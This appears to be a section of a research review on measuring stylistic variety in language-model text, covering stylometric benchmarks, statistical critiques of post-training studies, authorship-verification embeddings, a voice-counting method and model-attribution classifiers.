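A writer's style changes over the course of a text, which Milička, Marklová and Cvrček took into account in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They split texts from a corpus of contemporary British English in two, gave models the first 500 words of each and compared the models' continuations with the human ones. The later human passages were on average 1.5 points more informational on Biber's first dimension than the openings, so a model that perfectly preserved the style of the opening would differ from the human continuation.

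Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the scores of the two human passages on a dimension, and $v_{\text{model}}$ the score of the model's continuation. The benchmark score for that dimension is

$$b=\frac{\text{average of }(v_2-v_{\text{model}})}{\text{standard error of }(v_2-v_1)}$$

The overall score is the square root of the sum of the six dimensions' squared values, and a lower score is better.

The denominator is a standard error, which shrinks as the number of texts grows. If a model's average shift is half the standard deviation of the differences between human passages, its score is 10 with 400 texts and 20 with 1,600, though the model writes no differently. Scores are therefore comparable between models tested on the same texts, but not between corpora. This affects the benchmark's comparison of English with Czech. Even the best model scored close to 40 in Czech, a level that only the worst models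 exceeded in English. The Czech version also has eight dimensions instead of six, which tends to lengthen the vector.

In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B did best, with an overall shift comparable to the difference between two consecutive human passages. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, was also close to human writing on the third dimension, where most other models were not. Most models shifted toward more informational, more explicit and less abstract writing. This fits the results for individual features. Nominalizations raise the explicitness score, and agentless passives, which GPT-4o used at about half the human rate, raise the abstraction score.

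Dimension scores can also hide changes in individual features. The models' scores on the narrative dimension changed little, but *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* finds that tuned models generally use more participial clauses and fewer past-tense verbs than people. More participial clauses raise the narrative score and fewer past-tense verbs lower it, so the two changes may partly cancel out. Researchers should therefore report individual features alongside dimension scores.

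The benchmark averages shifts over all texts, so it cannot detect a loss of variety by itself. Milička and colleagues' plots of individual texts are more informative. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed on some texts, and its outputs for them fell at almost the same point, around −30 on the first dimension and 7.5 on the fourth, while the base version's outputs were spread out. A researcher would have to read the tuned model's outputs to tell whether they show a real collapse onto one style for those inputs or a stock response.

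GPT-3.5 differed in that its fiction shifted on the first two dimensions between completion and chat modes, while its news and academic prose stayed relatively stable. OpenAI had tuned both versions, so neither is a true base model. Giving the chat version ChatGPT's long system prompt also shifted its style considerably, so some of what looks like an effect of training may depend on the instructions given with a request.

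### A null result for four pairs

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about post-training. The study matches fixed patterns in the text to count 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons, em dashes and phrases such as "delve into". Each model wrote 1,000 texts from 15 essay prompts on subjects such as remote work and climate change.

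Mahapatra calculated an amplification ratio for each feature by dividing its rate in the model's output by its rate in a large sample of training data. A ratio of 1 means the feature is as common in the model's output as in the sample. The table shows the mean ratio across features for four pairs of base and tuned models.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
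| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

Mahapatra concludes from the p-values that post-training does not cause or worsen the characteristic style of AI text. But the mean ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and a thirteenfold increase with a p-value of 0.26 suggests a problem with the test.

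One or two features determine most of the mean. Tuned OLMo's ratio for headings is 2,097, about 84 per cent of the sum of all 24 ratios. This ratio depends on the comparison corpus. Mahapatra used Dolma for OLMo and the Pile for the other three pairs. Headings make up 0.000042 per cent of Dolma and 0.034 per cent of the Pile. OLMo's ratio would have been about 2.6 if measured against the Pile.

The one apparent decrease also depends on a single feature. In base Llama 3.1, "delve into" has a ratio of 178, about 60 per cent of that model's total. Without this phrase, the base model's mean would be about 5.2 and the tuned model's would be at least 7.3, because no feature of the tuned model has a ratio above 87.5. The 14 per cent decrease would then be an increase of at least 40 per cent.

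Mahapatra does not name the test behind the p-values, but a test of average differences would fail here. Suppose tuning changes one of the 24 ratios, such as the one for headings, by x and leaves the rest alone. The average change and its standard error are then both x/24. However large x is, the t-statistic is 1 and the p-value is 0.33, which is not significant.

Even with a better test, a p-value above 0.05 would not show that base and tuned models are the same. Showing that would require a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any change that matters. If OLMo's p-value came from a paired t-test, the 95 per cent interval for the change in its mean ratio would run from about −76 to +270. The base model's mean was only 8, so a fall of 76 is impossible, and a rise of 270 would make the mean more than 30 times as large.

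The Mistral comparison is also flawed because it pairs the version 0.3 base model with the version 0.2 Instruct model. Any difference, or lack of one, could reflect the change of version.

### Log ratios and paired tests

The next table shows six invented features that all become at least twice as common after tuning. The last column gives the number of doublings, the base-2 logarithm of the tuned ratio divided by the base ratio.

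| Feature | Base ratio | Tuned ratio | Difference | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 20 | 160 | 140 | 3 |
| Bullet points | 4 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| Numbered lists | 3 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| "In conclusion" | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| "However" | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| "Robust" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A paired t-test on the differences gives a p-value of 0.26, because headings account for most of the average and most of its uncertainty. The same test on the doublings gives a p-value below 0.001, because the six features changed by similar amounts on this scale, which makes the consistent increase easy to detect.

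The p-value also depends on pairing. If the researcher takes logarithms but compares the six base values with the six tuned values as separate groups, the p-value is about 0.10. Headings are far more amplified than "robust" in both models, and this difference obscures the effect of tuning. A paired test avoids the problem by comparing each feature only with itself.

Log ratios also remove the unstable human baseline. For a feature with rates $P_{\text{base}}$ and $P_{\text{tuned}}$ in the two models and $P_{\text{human}}$ in the corpus,

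$$\log\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}}{P_{\text{human}}}-\log\frac{P_{\text{base}}}{P_{\text{human}}}=\log\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}}{P_{\text{base}}}$$

The choice between Dolma and the Pile would then make no difference to the estimated effect of tuning on OLMo.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers usually add a small constant to every count. Increases and decreases can cancel out in an average of logarithms, so a study should also report the average absolute change. Features such as headings and lists tend to occur together, so a firm conclusion about one pair of models still requires resampling the prompts, and 15 prompts are few for this.

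### What survives of the claim

Mahapatra's data do support the narrower claim that post-training is not the only reason a model's essays differ from its training data. In the four base models, 17 to 20 of the 24 features differed from the corpus rate by more than 10 per cent.

Genre is another reason, as Mahapatra argues. The corpora contain many kinds of documents, while the prompts all ask for expository essays. Essays that people write about remote work would probably also contain "in conclusion" more often than the average web page does. Human essays on the same 15 prompts would show how much of the amplification is due to the task.

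Base Llama 3.1 also uses "delve into" frequently, so a supposed mark of tuned models can appear before tuning. Milička and colleagues note that the pretraining data of recent base models may include text by other language models, which could explain the phrase's frequency. Comparisons with a 2024 base model may therefore understate how much post-training changed the style of earlier models.

These results are compatible with those of Reinhart and colleagues, who studied grammar and used a human continuation of the same text as the baseline. Mahapatra's mean ratio mostly reflects layout, since the three features for headings and lists account for 98 per cent of its variation between models. Mahapatra's comparison of base and tuned models measures average rates, not how much texts by the same model differ, despite the word "collapse" in the title.

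### Feature lists go out of date

Punctuation can quickly lose its value as a distinguishing feature. In Mahapatra's study, models used em dashes at only 18 per cent of the corpus rate on average, although many readers treat frequent em dashes as a sign of AI writing. GPT-4o Mini had the highest rate, at 129 per cent of the corpus rate. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports tests of twelve tuned models from five companies. Meta's Llama models produced no em dashes in about 40,000 words, and the rate fell sharply between generations of OpenAI's models. Eight human essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, with a range of 0.33 to 17.12. A fall in a model's em dash rate may only mean that its developer responded to complaints.

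People's word use changes too. *llm style* describes a study by Mak and Walasek of 4,820 reports by British psychology students. Eight words associated with ChatGPT became much more common in 2023 and 2024, then declined in 2025. Human texts from these years are a poor baseline for such words because some of the students probably used ChatGPT.

Newer models differ from human writers in other ways. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) studies constructions that slow readers down, including strings of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail"). All nine of the recent large models tested, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6, used the last construction more often than comparable human writing did.

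To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back. If a construction becomes rarer after translation, the same content could have been expressed without it. Translation software favours common wording, so human sentences would probably change too. But rare word pairs showed little or no change for the Olmo 3 base model, more for Olmo 3 Instruct and most for Olmo 3 Think, which suggests that post-training contributes to the pattern. The pattern can also weaken between releases, as Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features.

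A list based on the known habits of tuned models also biases the comparison. If researchers choose "tapestry" because GPT-4o overuses it, base models will almost certainly look more human on that feature. Biber compiled his list decades before these models existed, so it is a better core set of features to keep fixed for comparisons over time. Researchers can add newer features if they choose them using one set of models and test them on another. They should also keep the complete outputs, because a model may no longer be available when someone notices a new habit to count.

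## Measuring with authorship-verification models

Authorship-verification models learn from examples which differences tend to separate one writer from another, so a researcher does not have to choose in advance which function words or grammatical features to count. Many of these models use a style embedding, a vector that a neural network computes from a text. If the vectors of two texts are close enough, the model classifies the texts as the work of one author. A study of post-training can use these classifications to estimate how many different writers a language model's output seems to come from.

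### Training a style embedding

Developers usually train a style embedding by contrast. They give the network a text, a second text by the same author and several texts by other authors. Training then adjusts the network so that the two texts by one author move closer together and the others move further away. For a text with vector $u$, a common training loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(u,v)/t}}{e^{\cos(u,v)/t}+\sum_k e^{\cos(u,w_k)/t}}$$

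where $v$ is the vector of the author's other text, the $w_k$ are the vectors of texts by other people, and t is a small constant that exaggerates differences in similarity. Suppose t is 0.1 and the similarity is 0.6 for the author's other text and 0.5 and 0.3 for texts by two other people. The fraction is then 0.71 and the loss 0.35. If training raises the first similarity to 0.8, the fraction becomes 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

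*Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, now a standard embedding of this kind. One version was trained on more than 300 million Reddit comments by a million users, according to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024). LUAR relies on this large and varied group of authors to keep topic out of the embedding. If someone posts about both cycling and tax law, the network can match the two posts only by what they share, which is more likely to be style. But many people keep returning to one subject, so training also rewards the network for using topic to identify them. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) acknowledges that completely separating style from topic "may be beyond reach".

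*StyleDistance* (2024) describes an embedding that controls for topic more directly. Its developers had a language model write pairs of sentences with nearly the same content but a controlled difference in style, such as "The council can't fix the roof" and "The council cannot fix the roof". The network is trained to place such sentences apart, so it can't rely on content. But it learns from a list of stylistic features chosen by the developers, while LUAR can pick up any habit that distinguishes real people.

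Training a network to recognize authors also teaches it to ignore the ways one person's texts normally vary. If post-training removes only that kind of variation, LUAR distances may hardly change, even though Burrows' Delta or a count of grammatical features would fall. A style embedding is therefore better suited to counting apparent authors than to measuring all stylistic variety.

### Which embeddings capture style

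*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compares 40 ways of representing texts on 96 datasets in seven languages. The table gives its English results for four style embeddings. CISR was trained on pairs of texts by the same author on different topics, and STAR was trained on writing from social media, blogs and books. Scores are out of 100, and chance is about 50 in the two verification columns.

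| Embedding | Finding an author's other texts | Verification, topic helps | Verification, topic does not help | Matching style despite a text on the same topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR (Reddit Million User version) | 75.7 | 86.8 | 61.1 | 11.3 |
| STAR | 67.0 | 88.4 | 58.3 | 14.1 |
| StyleDistance | 49.6 | 75.5 | 62.2 | 44.2 |
| CISR | 45.9 | 79.4 | 65.6 | 32.3 |

LUAR is much better than StyleDistance at finding an author's other texts, but part of its advantage comes from topic. The last column tests whether an embedding can match texts by style despite a distractor on the same topic, and LUAR succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. When topic gives no clue to authorship, all four embeddings score between 58 and 66 on verification, so recognizing people by style alone remains difficult.

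StyleDistance leads in the last column partly because its training data included two of the eleven datasets behind that column. Without those two, its lead over CISR shrinks to about two points.

Embeddings designed to capture meaning do worse on style. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a leading model on a benchmark of meaning, scored 34.7 overall, against 50.7 for LUAR. Counts of 390 function words and 69 short phrases scored 36.5 overall, but they scored 43.1 at finding an author's other texts, close to CISR's result.

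No embedding was best at everything, so a study of narrowing should use LUAR together with StyleDistance or CISR. If a model's texts become more alike under both embeddings, repeated content is less likely to explain the change. If only the LUAR distances fall, the model may be repeating its ideas more than its style.

### Setting a threshold

Researchers need a threshold to judge authorship from a distance, and thresholds do not transfer between embeddings. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six embeddings on Amazon reviews of about 700 words. The cosine distance that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs ranged from 0.12 to 0.40 across the embeddings. For the version of LUAR in the table, it was 0.265, with an average distance of 0.197 for same-author pairs and 0.371 for different-author pairs.

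*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) recommends LUAR because human pairs provide fixed points of this kind, but those pairs should match the texts under study. In Gupta and Ishihara's data, each reviewer wrote about a different kind of product in every review. People who answer the same prompt share a topic and a genre, so LUAR will usually rate their texts as more similar. A threshold based on mixed topics would therefore produce too many false same-author matches.

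The threshold should not come from the model's own texts either. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* sets its threshold at the median distance between texts in its training data, whose authors are known. If the threshold were the median distance between a model's responses, half of all pairs of responses would count as the work of one author, however varied the responses were.

### Counting voices

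The following procedure estimates how many of the voices requested from a model remain distinct.

1. Collect texts by different people for each prompt, with the same genre and length as the model's responses.
2. Compute the distance between every two people's texts on the same prompt. Set the threshold so that 5 per cent of these pairs fall below it. This is the false-match rate, f.
3. Have the base and tuned models answer the same prompts in the same set of personas, at least twice in each. The base model will need an opening or worked examples in each voice.
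4. For each model, find the share of pairs from different personas, on the same prompt, that fall below the threshold. Call this p.
5. Find the same share for pairs of responses in a single persona. This is the hit rate, h.
6. Resample the prompts and the human authors, and repeat the calculation to obtain a confidence interval.

The researcher can compare models instead of personas by using pairs of responses from different models in step 4 and pairs from a single model in step 5.

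If a share s of persona pairs really have the same voice, then $p = sh + (1-s)f$, which gives

$$s=\frac{p-f}{h-f}$$

This share can also be expressed as a number of voices. If a model used k voices equally often, two randomly chosen texts would have the same voice with probability 1/k. With m personas, that probability is $1/m+(1-1/m)s$, so the effective number of voices is

$$k=\frac{1}{1/m+(1-1/m)\,s}$$

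The numbers in the next table are invented. Ten people and ten personas answer each of 50 prompts. Within each group, this gives 45 pairs of different members per prompt and 2,250 pairs in total.

| Invented example | People | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people or personas judged to be one author (p) | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Same persona judged to be one author (h) | | 55% | 95% |
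| Persona pairs estimated to have the same voice (s) | | 8% | 37% |
| Effective number of voices (k) | 10 | 5.8 | 2.3 |

In this example, a model asked for ten voices produces about six distinct ones before tuning and about two after, which is a collapse across requested voices. The rise in h from 55 to 95 per cent is a separate change and shows that each persona has become more consistent.

The researcher has to measure the hit rate on the tuned model's own text. People who answered a prompt twice might match their own earlier text 60 per cent of the time. If the researcher used that figure for the tuned model, s would rise to 60 per cent and the effective number of voices would fall to 1.6. The researcher would then be counting some of the extra consistency within each persona as a merging of personas.

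The share of matching pairs is also a safer measure than the number of groups found by clustering the texts. Persona A may match persona B, and B may match C, even though A and C do not match. The number of groups then depends on the clustering rule.

One person can have several voices in this sense. Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, modelled the styles of 40,000 people who wrote Reddit comments, novels, mailing-list emails or Wikipedia contributions. A single cluster of styles best described only 21 per cent of them. Another 61 per cent needed two to four clusters, and 18 per cent needed five or more. A model with six distinct voices may therefore have no more range than one versatile writer.

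### Short texts, new genres and machine text

The main risk of this method is that it assumes the false-match rate measured on human writing also applies to a model's writing. According to *New Repo* (2023), an announcement by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, LUAR's developers tested how well it transferred between three collections of human writing: Amazon reviews, fan fiction and Reddit comments.

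Some habits that distinguish people may not help distinguish a language model's personas. One Reddit user might misspell "definitely" and another might never use capital letters, while a tuned model usually spells and punctuates correctly in every persona. A network that relies on such habits could attribute two quite different personas to the same author.

Authorship is hard to verify from short texts, even when the authors are human. *PersonalBench* (2026) tested LUAR on 2,500 pairs of blog posts by the same author and 2,500 pairs by different authors. With single posts, there was a 76 per cent chance that LUAR would rate a random same-author pair as more similar than a random different-author pair. The chance rose to 96 per cent when five posts were combined on each side.

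A study of personas can use the same remedy by combining each persona's responses to the same five prompts, and it needs to combine the human texts in the same way. As with Delta, combining responses hides the variation between them, so it can show whether personas differ but not how consistent each one is.

Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, measured the effects of genre and time using more than 150,000 pairs of German texts from one fan-fiction site, where the same people write stories, reviews and forum posts. The researchers compared a classifier based on stylistic features, a multilingual style embedding and a Google Gemma model they fine-tuned for verification. They scored each method with F1, which penalizes both missed and false matches.

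Gemma did best on every test set. It scored 0.89 on pairs of reviews after training on reviews, but about 0.2 less after training on stories or forum posts. Training on a mixture of genres helped. The version trained this way scored 0.77 on pairs of one review and one forum post, close to the best result for two forum posts (0.78). Reviews remained the easiest genre when all texts were the same length and all genres had the same amount of training data.

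The style embedding was less sensitive to genre, probably because Kiefer and colleagues adjusted only its threshold. Counting voices still requires a separate threshold for each genre, and personas should write in the same genre. Otherwise, a persona that answers in verse may look like a new author only because the genre changed.

Scores also fell by up to 0.21 as the time between two texts grew towards ten years. Human reference texts should therefore come from a short period, or changes in people's writing over the years will become part of the baseline.

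Kiefer and colleagues found no measurable loss of accuracy on texts from 2023 to 2025, after AI writing assistants became common. This is only indirect evidence about machine text, because the test compares time periods and nobody knows how many of the recent posts involved AI. The result suggests that verification still works for people on that site, but a language model's own output could differ much more from the verification model's training data.

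### Can a tuned model leave its own voice?

If a tuned model can write convincingly as many different people, its usual style is a default that users can change. Researchers have tested whether models can do this by giving them samples of a person's writing and checking the imitations with authorship-verification methods.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) used texts by 400 ordinary writers. Six tuned models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were given five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and wrote a new version of that text from the summary. Two verification models, which were right 88 to 91 per cent of the time on human texts, then judged whether the original and the new version had the same author. For comparison, four of the six tuned models also wrote versions from the summary alone.

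| Judged to be by the same author, ranges for four models from Wang and colleagues | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Forum posts | 49–57% | 56–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The middle column shows that text from a model given no samples of a journalist's writing still passed as that journalist's more than nine times in ten, apparently because both texts covered the same events in the same genre. This suggests that the high figures for news and email don't reflect successful imitation. The gain from the samples is a better measure of imitation. It was 2 to 4 points for news, about 11 for email, 6 to 13 for forum posts and 7 to 11 for blogs. In a follow-up test, giving the models up to ten samples made little difference.

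In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) held the content constant by asking GPT-4o to rewrite the same email, set of text messages and set of tweets in the style of many different people. Their four prompting methods ranged from a single instruction to a procedure in which GPT-4o drafted several plans and voted on them. Six verification methods, including LUAR and STAR, rejected most of the imitations. The elaborate prompts had no consistent advantage over the simple one.

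LUAR and STAR rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. On emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69 per cent higher for the imitations. GPT-4o's texts also had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the writing of the people it imitated. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR and STAR may partly be detecting machine text. This is plausible, since *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) cites studies in which stylistic features learned from human authors also separated machine text from human text.

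*PersonalBench* found a similar pattern when Qwen 3 32B imitated 50 bloggers. LUAR similarity averaged 0.76 between posts by the same blogger and 0.63 between posts by different bloggers, but only 0.48 to 0.51 between the imitations and their targets. By this measure, other bloggers' posts were on average closer to the target's writing than Qwen's imitations were. The imitations were still closer to the intended blogger (0.497) than to the wrong one (0.459), so the samples had some effect.

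An embedding may place all of a model's personas in a separate region from human writing. If the personas share a strong machine signature, they could fall within the threshold for a single author and be counted as one voice, despite differences that readers would notice. Researchers should therefore check the count with Delta or grammatical features, which show what the personas have in common.

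Gupta and Ishihara's study uses the most recent models. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. Each time, they gave a model three reviews by one reviewer and asked it to imitate that reviewer in a review of a different kind of product. Each model wrote 400 reviews. They counted an imitation as successful if its LUAR distance from the reviewer's own texts was below 0.265.

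| Model | Average distance from the reviewer's texts | Judged to be the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.48 | 0% |

GPT 5.2 Pro also had no successes. These rates are worse than they look, because some pairs of reviews by different people also fall below the threshold. If distances between reviews by the same author and by different authors are both normally distributed with equal spread, the published averages and effect size imply that about 7 per cent of different-author pairs would pass. On that rough estimate, five of the six models did worse than a randomly chosen reviewer would.

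Gemini succeeded mostly by copying. Under each of two prompts, including one that forbade copying, its reviews contained about 700 sentences taken word for word from the samples. The reviewers' own texts, when compared with one another, contained 58 repeated sentences. Any study that uses verification to measure range should check for copying, since a model can seem to adopt a new voice by reusing someone's sentences.

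A model that fails to match its targets may still have more than one voice. GPT 5.2, for example, might produce 100 distinct styles that all miss their targets. To check this, researchers would have to compare the imitations with one another, as the voice-counting procedure does.

Gupta and Ishihara come closest with a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. Reviews by the Gemini, Claude and GPT models are spread about as widely on the map as the human reviews, while those by Grok and DeepSeek are more tightly grouped. The map was made with t-SNE, which does not preserve distances well, so average distances in the original embedding would be better evidence of spread. Each model's reviews also form a largely separate cluster, which matters for identifying which model wrote a review.

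None of these imitation studies includes a base model, so they cannot show that post-training caused the difficulty. A base model might do better, because its training rewards continuing a text in the same style. Researchers could test this by giving the base and tuned versions of one model the same three reviews and the title of a fourth, with no chat template, and checking both outputs for copied sentences.

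### When many people use the same model

Post-training could also affect variety in human writing if many people use one model to revise or draft their texts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* reports an experiment with 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all published before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrote each text. The researchers scored every text for writing complexity and compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting.

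They summarize the result as a 21 to 50 per cent fall in variance. The percentages in the table, calculated from their rounded variances for two instructions, vary more.

| Model and instruction | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, correct syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, correct syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
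| Llama 3 70B, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3 70B, correct syntax and grammar | +23% | −24% |

Variance fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons and rose only in Llama's corrected abstracts. Every fall except the one in Gemini's rephrased stories was statistically significant under Levene's test. The meaning of the texts changed little, since 87 per cent of the rewrites had an embedding similarity above 0.95 with the original.

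Rewriting also removed some clues about the authors' traits. Classifiers trained on original texts to predict traits such as age, gender and personality scored about six F1 points lower on the rewritten versions, although they still did better than chance.

The researchers also tracked published stories, local news and abstracts from 2018 onwards. The variance of writing complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release, though it had already been falling in abstracts. The share of texts that a detector classified as AI-written helped predict later declines in variance for stories and abstracts, but not for news. These results are consistent with the experiment, but changes in who was writing, or what they wrote about, could also have contributed.

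The experiment shows that these models can make a collection of human texts more uniform in complexity. It does not isolate the effect of post-training, because all three models were tuned and no base model rewrote the same texts. It also did not compare the models with human editors, and an editor who corrected the grammar of 1,000 stories would probably reduce their variance too. Both comparisons are feasible. A base model can rewrite a text if the prompt contains worked examples.

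In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can restore their own style by editing a language model's draft. They asked 81 people to write texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. Each participant wrote some texts alone and edited others that OpenAI's o4-mini had drafted from details the participant supplied. The researchers compared the texts using LUAR.

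Editing made the drafts 0.55 standard deviations more similar to the participant's unassisted writing and 0.41 standard deviations less similar to the model's writing. The edits were partly personal, because they moved texts closer to the participant's own style than to other participants' styles. Some of the edits that brought a text closer to its editor's own writing introduced unusual punctuation or possible typos. This supports the concern that LUAR relies partly on irregularities that a tuned model rarely produces.

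The edited texts nevertheless remained closer to the model's writing than to the participant's own. Edited texts by different people were also 1.42 standard deviations more alike than texts people wrote alone, though less alike than the unedited drafts. Participants did not seem to notice, since they rated their edited texts to be just as representative of their style as the texts they wrote alone.

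Participants did different tasks with and without the model, so LUAR compared, for example, someone's edited vows with their unassisted apology. Because LUAR is sensitive to topic, these comparisons may have underestimated how much personal style the edited texts contained, as Baumler and colleagues acknowledge.

This study does not isolate the effect of post-training either, because all the drafts came from one tuned model and people who edit any draft are likely to keep some of its wording. To separate these effects, researchers could give participants drafts by a base model, its tuned version and another person, all based on the same details. A simpler way to vary only the training is to apply style embeddings to text from successive OLMo checkpoints, but this leaves out human editing.

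## Reading the accuracy of classifiers that name the model

A classifier trained on several models' outputs can often identify which model wrote a new text, with accuracy above 90%. Such accuracy suggests that post-training hasn't made every assistant write alike, but it is compatible with a loss of variety, because accuracy depends on how far apart two styles are relative to how much each one varies.

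### Separation relative to spread

Suppose a single number describes the style of each text. The numbers for models A and B follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and their means are d apart. The best classifier puts its threshold halfway between the means, and its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Before tuning, the means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so the classifier is right 84 per cent of the time. Tuning then halves the standard deviation and brings the means to 1.5 apart. Accuracy rises to 93 per cent, although the models are now closer together.

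The table adds two other possible effects of tuning. The differences are root mean squares over pairs of texts.

| | Gap between means | Standard deviation | Difference within a model | Difference between models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.45 | 84% |
| Closer and less varied | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.66 | 93% |
| Gap and spread both halved | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 84% |
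| Closer, equally varied | 1.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.06 | 77% |

In the third row, every distance is half what it was before tuning, but accuracy is unchanged. Accuracy alone would not show that each model's style has narrowed and that the models have become more alike.

Classifiers also combine many small differences. Suppose two models differ by 0.6 standard deviations on each of 25 independent features. A classifier that uses one feature is right 62 per cent of the time, but one that uses all 25 is right 93 per cent of the time. A reader who notices only a few features could reasonably find the two models alike.

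### Accuracy before and after tuning

The best-known study of this kind is by Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They studied three groups of models:

- The chat group contained GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.
- The instruct group contained the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3.
- The base group contained the same four models before tuning.

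They collected 11,000 texts from each model. For each group of models, they fine-tuned a text-embedding network on 10,000 texts per model to identify which model wrote a text, then tested it on the remaining 1,000 per model. They also repeated the experiment on altered versions of the texts.

| Text given to the classifier, from Sun and colleagues | Chat (chance 20%) | Instruct (chance 25%) | Base (chance 25%) |
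|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Punctuation and other special characters removed | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Special characters removed and words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Markdown formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Summarized | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

The tuned models are easier to identify than the base models in every row. This doesn't establish that tuning made them more distinct, because the two groups were also given different tasks. The tuned models answered requests from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, while the base models continued web pages from FineWeb, a pretraining dataset. Imitating varied web pages probably increases a base model's spread, which makes the model harder to identify.

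The sampling settings also differed. The instruct models always chose the most likely token, while the base models sampled at temperature 0.6 with a repetition penalty. The temperature may not matter much, because a classifier that Sun and colleagues trained to distinguish two of the sampling methods in the tuned Llama model's text was at most 59.6 per cent accurate, against 50 per cent for guessing. That test did not cover the repetition penalty.

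Most of the gap between the instruct and base groups comes from one pair of models. Classifiers distinguished the base versions of Llama and Qwen with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.8 per cent for the instruct versions. Accuracy was at least 95.7 per cent for every other base pair. If the errors in the four-way test follow the same pattern, the Llama and Qwen pair accounts for about 8 of the 9 points between the groups. The size of the gap also depends on the classifier. With BERT, an older network, accuracy was 91.5 per cent for the instruct group and 66.0 per cent for the base group, a gap of more than 25 points.

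Sun and colleagues also report 96.8 per cent accuracy at telling the base version of Qwen2.5 7B from its instruct version. They don't describe a common set of prompts for this comparison, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell web pages from answers to requests. Even with matched prompts, this figure would show that tuning changed Qwen's style, but not that it made the style less varied.

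### What rewriting removes

Layout explains only part of the accuracy. The classifier still named the right model 91.4 per cent of the time when Sun and colleagues asked the instruct models for plain text, and 93.0 per cent of the time when they asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words.

The shuffled texts are the closest to traditional stylometry, because shuffling leaves only the words and how often each occurs. The classifier still identified 88.9 per cent of these texts in both tuned groups. Function words provide some of the evidence, since Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chat models. But the shuffled texts also keep content words, so this result does not isolate style.

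Paraphrasing is a better way to separate wording from content. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the responses, and accuracy stayed above 91 per cent for both tuned groups. They conclude that the models' responses differ in content as well as wording. But a paraphrase usually keeps the order of the points and the amount of detail, and may keep some of the original phrasing.

Later work found a larger effect. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies identified which of seven models wrote a passage 98.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 53.1 per cent after paraphrasing and 29.0 per cent after a rewrite in another style. The results may differ partly because Sun and colleagues trained new classifiers on the paraphrased text. A new classifier can learn from whatever evidence remains, while one trained on the original text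 may rely on words that the paraphrase replaced.

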